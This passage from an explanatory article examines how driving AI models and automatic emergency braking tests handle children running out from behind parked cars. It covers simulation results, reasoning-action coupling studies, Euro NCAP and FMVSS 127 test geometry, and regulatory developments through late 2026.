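| AutoVLA, after open-loop training | 75% | 23% | 98% |
| AutoVLA, after closed-loop training | 12% | 79% | 92% |
| ReCogDrive, original | 44% | 15% | 75% |
| ReCogDrive, after open-loop training | 10% | 43% | 79% |
| ReCogDrive, after closed-loop training | 5% | 86% | 95% |

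Even the best version hit one in 20 simulated pedestrians. The scenes are much harder than an ordinary street because someone steps out in every one, but the expert drove through all of them without a collision.

### A real van and a dummy on a rope

Luo's team also used ReCogDrive to control the speed of a Ford E-Transit van in an empty parking lot, with no further training on real driving. A rope pulled a child-sized dummy on a wheeled board from behind a parked vehicle. Each version of the model had five runs with the dummy and five without. A run counted as safe if the safety driver did not have to brake. The speeds and times are medians.

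| Version | Safe runs | Speed when the dummy appeared | Time left to reach its path | Lowest speed in runs without the dummy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 of 5 | 4.0 m/s | 1.9 s | 3.6 m/s |
| After open-loop training | 4 of 5 | 2.9 m/s | 3.6 s | 3.9 m/s |
| After closed-loop training | 2 of 5 | 4.4 m/s | 1.9 s | 3.4 m/s |

The version that did best in simulation did not do best here. The researchers suggest that closed-loop training improved only the first half second of each plan, because the simulator carried out only that part.

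With so few runs, a gap as wide as one against four would arise by chance about one time in five. After open-loop training, the van was going 2.9 m/s when the dummy appeared, slower than the 3.9 m/s it typically fell to in runs without one. The speeds should have been similar if the two setups looked the same until then. The difference may be normal variation between runs, or the cameras may have picked up some sign of the dummy or the rope.

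The model took about 0.8 seconds to process each image, far longer than the 0.3 seconds assumed for automated cars in earlier calculations. At 4 m/s, the van travels 3.2 m in that time, so with braking at 7 m/s² it needs about 4.3 m in total to stop. The hardest training scenes leave 4.4 m for stopping. With a delay this long, the van has to rely mainly on slowing early, and no version of the model brought it to a complete stop.

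### Written reasons and "what if" questions

Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics and car company, tries to teach a driving model the reasons for caution as well as the behavior. *DriveFoundry* (2026) describes a system whose training data link each driving decision to the facts that caused it, in the form "Because [factors], the ego vehicle [decisions]". Each factor must state what matters about a pedestrian, for example that they are entering the car's path, and not just the label "pedestrian".

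The data also contain "what if" questions, which change one fact and ask what follows. In one scene, a pedestrian crosses in front of the car beside a row of parked vehicles. The question asks what could happen if another pedestrian steps out from behind one of them, and the answer says the car should keep yielding and check the gaps before moving off. Another question asks why an SUV might have stopped beside a crosswalk, the situation that leads to multiple-threat crashes. The answer treats a hidden pedestrian as "a possibility to check, not an observed fact".

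This is close to what hazard training teaches new drivers. But the system's label for adjusting speed covers road shape and poor visibility and explicitly excludes blind spots caused by vehicles. Annotators therefore have no obvious label for a driver who slows down only because a parked van might be hiding someone.

Xiaomi's measured gains mostly concern things other than slowing down for hidden pedestrians. In 298 critical scenes, people who did not know which model had written each explanation accepted 84.2 percent of those from Xiaomi's model and 78.5 percent of those from Nvidia's Alpamayo 2 Super. On the "what if" questions, another language model gave Xiaomi's model a score of 61.1 out of 100, with no other model's score for comparison.

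The company also added parts to its model one at a time and measured the collision rate on 2,574 recorded examples. The rate fell from 17.05 percent with path planning alone to 16.38 percent with added training in perception. Adding the causal reasoning lowered it only to 16.07 percent. The next two parts made a larger difference. One that scores candidate paths lowered the rate to 13.17 percent, and one that predicts what the cameras will record next lowered it to 11.40 percent.

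Causal reasoning helped far more in pairs of scenes that look alike but call for different responses, such as a broken-down vehicle and a queue of traffic. The model handled 73.5 percent of clips with stationary vehicles correctly, up from 45.5 percent. Like Luo's controls, these pairs force a model to learn which detail matters. None of Xiaomi's tests isolates hidden pedestrians, and its road tests measured only whether the software could run fast enough, which it did at ten decisions a second.

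### Whether the words steer the car

If a model's written reasons give it human-like anticipation, changing those reasons should change how it drives. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) compared models trained with and without written reasoning and found little difference in their planning scores. Removing information about the car's own motion and route lowered the scores sharply.

Other researchers have altered the reasoning of already trained models. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) inserted reasons for emergency braking, turning and hard acceleration into a model's reasoning about the same scene. The planned paths were nearly identical as long as the model had either its camera images or a record of its own movement.

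*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of four models, including AutoVLA. The researchers replaced a model's stated reason, such as stopping for a pedestrian in the crosswalk, with a statement that the way was clear. To rule out sensitivity to wording, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. The change in the model's path was small compared with the effect of blanking the cameras.

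Nguyen and colleagues at Uber got a different result with Nvidia's Alpamayo v1.5. When they made the model "think" there was a pedestrian ahead on an empty simulated road, it traveled 14.9 m less in 5.9 seconds than it otherwise would have. An imaginary car cut the distance by 20.1 m. In the same team's tests of another model, ORION, the reasoning text affected the path but its meaning did not. Shuffling the words of a reason that made ORION slow down left the effect unchanged, and repeating the word "depicts" nearly doubled the effect.

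*CausalDriveBench* found no measurable influence of reasons on Alpamayo 1.5, which appears to conflict with the Uber team's result. Uber's team used simulated images unlike the real ones on which Nvidia had trained the model, which probably made it rely less on its cameras. The team treats its effect sizes as upper limits.

Language also seems unnecessary for the kind of caution Luo's team taught. They froze the part of ReCogDrive that handles images and language and trained only its planner, so the model cannot have begun slowing earlier because it reasoned better in words. LAW, which does not use language, responded to emerging pedestrians more than either VLA model.

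Written reasoning also takes time. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) argues that long explanations are too slow for real-time driving and that an explanation may justify an action after the fact. Xiaomi's model avoids most of the delay by passing along its intermediate results as numbers instead of sentences, but people cannot read those numbers.

A driving model's written reasoning may influence it most when a van blocks the view and the street looks empty, because the cameras provide little evidence against that reasoning. This influence can be harmful. On one simulated suburban route, Alpamayo v1.5 got stuck in all four attempts while writing about speed bumps and animals that were not there. When Uber's researchers replaced its reasoning with an instruction to accelerate, it finished the route every time.

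## Safety tests with a child who runs from behind parked cars

Luo's team ran its dummy test in a parking lot. Safety organizations use a similar scene on test tracks as a standard test of automatic emergency braking (AEB) in ordinary cars. AEB applies the brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted.

Two cars are parked one behind the other to the right of an empty lane. A child-sized dummy is on a movable platform just beyond the front car. The test car approaches at a steady speed, and the platform starts moving at a time set so that the dummy will meet a chosen point on the car's front if the car doesn't brake. The dummy's legs swing as it crosses, and nobody touches the brake pedal. The run ends when the car stops or hits the dummy, or when the dummy is no longer in its path.

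Euro NCAP, the European program that gives new cars star ratings, describes its version of the test in its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026). The American version is part of a binding federal safety standard, FMVSS 127, published in the eCFR as *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*.

| | Euro NCAP | FMVSS 127 |
|---|---|---|
| Dummy's speed | 5 km/h (3 mph) | 5 km/h (3 mph) |
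| Car's speed | 10 to 60 km/h (6 to 37 mph), in steps of 10 | Any speed from 10 to 50 km/h (6 to 31 mph) |
| Impact point across the car's front | 25, 50 or 75 percent of its width | 50 percent |
| Light | Day and night | Day |
| Result | Fewer points for a faster impact | Any contact is a failure |

The dummy that Euro NCAP calls a running child moves at 5 km/h (1.4 m/s), an adult's walking pace. The children Tomasch's team timed ran about twice as fast.

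In the European test, the carmaker predicts the result for each combination of speed and impact point, and a laboratory checks a few chosen at random. A car that starts at 60 km/h gets full points for a combination if it avoids the dummy, a quarter if it hits at 20 to 30 km/h, and none if it hits faster than that. The hidden-child test is worth up to 2.5 of the 20 points for protecting pedestrians and cyclists. Some of those points depend on how well the car handles variations, such as a dummy that moves 3 km/h faster or starts closer to the car's path.

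### How long the dummy is in view

The American rule requires the sides of the parked cars to be at least 2.2 m from the path of the test car's center. The dummy moves at 1.39 m/s and covers that distance in 1.58 seconds, which is roughly how long the car has to respond. A camera can see slightly past the corner of the parked car, which adds less than a tenth of a second to that time at 50 km/h.

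Part of that time goes to braking. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade association, assumed in its objections to the rule that brakes reach 0.9 g (8.8 m/s²) after building up for 0.3 seconds. The build-up costs about as much distance as 0.15 seconds of extra delay. At a speed *v* and full braking *a*, the time left for the car to detect the dummy and decide to brake is therefore roughly

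r = 1.58 − 0.15 − v/(2a)

| Car's speed | Needed for braking | Left for reacting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h (6 mph) | 0.30 s | 1.29 s |
| 20 km/h (12 mph) | 0.46 s | 1.12 s |
| 30 km/h (19 mph) | 0.62 s | 0.97 s |
| 40 km/h (25 mph) | 0.78 s | 0.81 s |
| 50 km/h (31 mph) | 0.93 s | 0.65 s |
| 60 km/h (37 mph), Euro NCAP only | 1.09 s | 0.49 s |

The last row assumes that the parked cars are positioned according to the American rule. At low speed, nearly any working system has time to react. At 50 km/h, braking takes up more than half of the available time, so both the brakes and the software have to be quick.

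The planned impact point also affects how much time the car has. If the dummy is due to meet a 1.8 m wide car a quarter of the way across its front instead of halfway, the dummy travels 0.45 m less and the car has 0.32 seconds less to respond. At 60 km/h, that leaves the car only 0.17 seconds to react and still stop in time. A car that needs 0.3 seconds would hit the dummy at about 22 km/h (14 mph) and earn a quarter of the points.

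The first version of the American rule was much harder for narrow cars. The alliance calculated that a car 1.57 m wide would have 0.35 seconds to react at 50 km/h, or 0.15 seconds if every permitted positioning error shortened that time. It argued that no AEB system could react in 0.15 seconds. NHTSA accepted the calculation in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), but not the conclusion that the whole rule was impracticable. It moved the parked cars out to the present 2.2 m, which by the same arithmetic raises the narrow car's reaction time from 0.35 to 0.65 seconds.

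### Results so far

Few published results cover the hidden child at each speed. In 2019 the American Automobile Association sent a child dummy out from between two parked cars in front of four new car models, and at 20 mph the cars hit it in 89 percent of runs. If the parked cars stood at a similar distance, the systems had about 0.9 seconds to react, so most of the failures came from slow or missed detection rather than too little room to stop.

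Cars have improved since then, though how much is in dispute. In 2024 NHTSA reported that one inexpensive model had met its requirements without having been designed for them. It also cited a different test, in which cars approach a stopped vehicle at 70 km/h (43 mph). The share of models that avoided the vehicle in every run rose from 10 percent to 56 percent in one model year. But NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* reports that in the agency's early tests of 2025 models, AEB still had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. The announcement gives no figures by speed and does not separate the hidden-child test from the others.

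Consistency is difficult because small delays in braking have large effects. The alliance pointed out that in NHTSA's own research on three vehicles, the moment of braking varied by at least 0.15 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes 0.15 seconds late travels another 2.1 m. A car that would otherwise have stopped just short of the dummy would hit it at about 22 km/h.

Carmakers asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h, or to pass a car that succeeded in, for example, five of seven runs. The agency refused both requests. A carmaker that wants to pass every time has to build in a margin, which also protects real children.

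### FMVSS 127 in late 2026

NHTSA issued the standard in May 2024 and estimated that it would save at least 360 lives a year. It applies to cars and light trucks built from September 1, 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers.

The alliance challenged the rule in the federal appeals court in Washington on January 17, 2025. The court put the case on hold that February at the government's request while the new administration reviewed the rule, and the case was still on hold in April 2026 (Harris, Cheatum and Brown 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*).

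On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadlines to September 2031 and September 2032. The 2029 date stands until the agency adopts a final rule, and the public has 60 days from the proposal's official publication to comment. NHTSA is also asking for evidence on whether the requirements are practicable and how often cars brake for no reason.

Jonathan Morrison, who runs the agency, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026), called the proposal "an unnecessary delay". The *Magnus White and Safe Streets for Everyone Act of 2026* (House Energy and Commerce Democrats, 2026), a bill in Congress, would set the deadline no later than September 1, 2029.

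### Slowing down in advance earns nothing

The test cannot show whether a car would slow down as a precaution near parked cars, because the tester chooses its speed. Under the American rule, the car must stay within 1.6 km/h of the test speed from four seconds before the expected impact until it warns the driver or brakes. If the software eased off the accelerator as the car approached the parked cars, the tester would have to press the pedal to keep the run valid.

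That is reasonable for emergency braking, which is a last resort in a car whose driver chooses the speed. A driverless car must also choose its own speed, which this leaves out. The table compares the test dummy with a child running at 2.8 m/s from behind the same parked cars, both timed to meet the middle of the car's front. The car has the 0.3-second delay and 7 m/s² of braking used in earlier examples.

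| Approach speed | Test dummy | Running child |
|---|---|---|
| 15 mph | Stops | Stops |
| 20 mph | Stops | Hits at 10 mph |
| 25 mph | Stops | Hits at 16 mph |
| 30 mph | Stops | Hits at 21 mph |

A car could pass the American test at every speed and still hit a running child at 21 mph, and only a slower approach would prevent that.

The scene is also much simpler than a street. The track is dry, the lane is straight, and in the American version nothing else stands within 7.4 m of the car's path. A dummy always comes out, so the test can't show whether a car drives differently past a school queue than past an ordinary row of parked cars. In Euro NCAP's version, the parked car nearest the dummy is a small family car with a low hood, which hides a child less well than the Suburban in Santa Monica did.

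### Rules that ask for anticipation

Lawmakers in Europe and at the United Nations have written broader requirements for driverless cars. The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426, in force since September 2022, sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles. It requires an automated driving system to show "anticipatory behaviour" toward other road users and to reduce risk when a situation could become critical. Its examples include "unobstructed and obstructed vulnerable road users", which covers the child behind the van. The EU introduced the regulation for small series of up to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year.

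The United Nations regulation on automated driving systems requires them to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver. The manufacturer has to support that with a safety case, tests and monitoring after the cars are on the road. A UN working party approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it on for a vote in June. Countries in the underlying treaty have six months to object after adoption, so the regulation could not take effect before about January 2027. The United States is not a party to that treaty, and NHTSA plans to ask the public how it should assess these systems.

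An earlier UN regulation, No. 157 on automated lane keeping, shows how much it matters how engineers define a careful driver. Its guidance models a careful driver's response when another car cuts in. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognize the risk and another 0.75 to start braking, and the brakes then need 0.6 seconds to reach full force. A driver with those reactions could avoid the test dummy only at about 10 km/h (6 mph) or less. A careful person who passes parked cars safely must therefore do more than react, and the dispute over Waymo's NIEON model was about the same point.

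Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for a level of safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make British roads safer overall than they would be without automated vehicles. The act became law in May 2024, and the government plans to implement it fully in the second half of 2027, with small passenger pilots from spring 2026.

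"Careful and competent" already had a legal meaning in Britain. A person commits the offense of careless driving by driving below the standard of a competent and careful driver, and courts consider both what the driver should have noticed and what the driver knew. If regulators applied the same reasoning to a fleet, a company whose cars had recorded a queue outside a school every weekday could not treat a child there as unexpected.

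### Measuring caution near hidden places

None of these rules gives a speed for passing a parked van. The European regulation suggests an overall benchmark of one death in 10 million hours of operation, but checking a fleet against it would take far too long to reveal a problem at school queues. A fleet that covers two million miles a week at an average of 15 mph needs about a year and a half to drive 10 million hours.

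A track test could measure caution directly if the car chose its own speed, which a driverless car can do. Testers would set out the same parked cars many times, with a dummy in only some runs, and record impact speeds and the time lost when nobody came out. Luo's paired scenes do this in simulation. Adding a crossing guard or children on the sidewalk to some runs would show whether the car slows more when the danger is greater. The layout would have to change between runs, or companies would tune their cars to it.

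Regulators could also use records of ordinary trips. Each time an automated car passed a parked car, software would simulate a child running out from the parked car's edge and calculate how fast the automated car would have hit them. This doesn't require a crash, and regulators could compare the results for schools, bus stops and quiet streets. They would have to set the child's speed and the braking rate themselves, because a company could otherwise choose figures that made its cars look safer. They would also need an independent record of some streets, since a car's log may leave out an object that blocked the view if its software failed to recognize it.

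The same calculation can compare automated cars with careful human drivers. Roadside cameras could measure how fast driving instructors, for example, pass the same row of parked cars. Suppose they slow to 15 mph and, because they expect trouble, react in 0.7 seconds. They would hit the running child in the table at about 14 mph. An automated car with a 0.3-second delay could travel at up to about 23 mph and hit the child no faster. At 23 mph, it would look less careful than the instructors but be just as safe for this child. The British wording, which compares levels of safety, seems to allow that. The European requirement for anticipatory behavior might not, if the car did not slow down as it passed.
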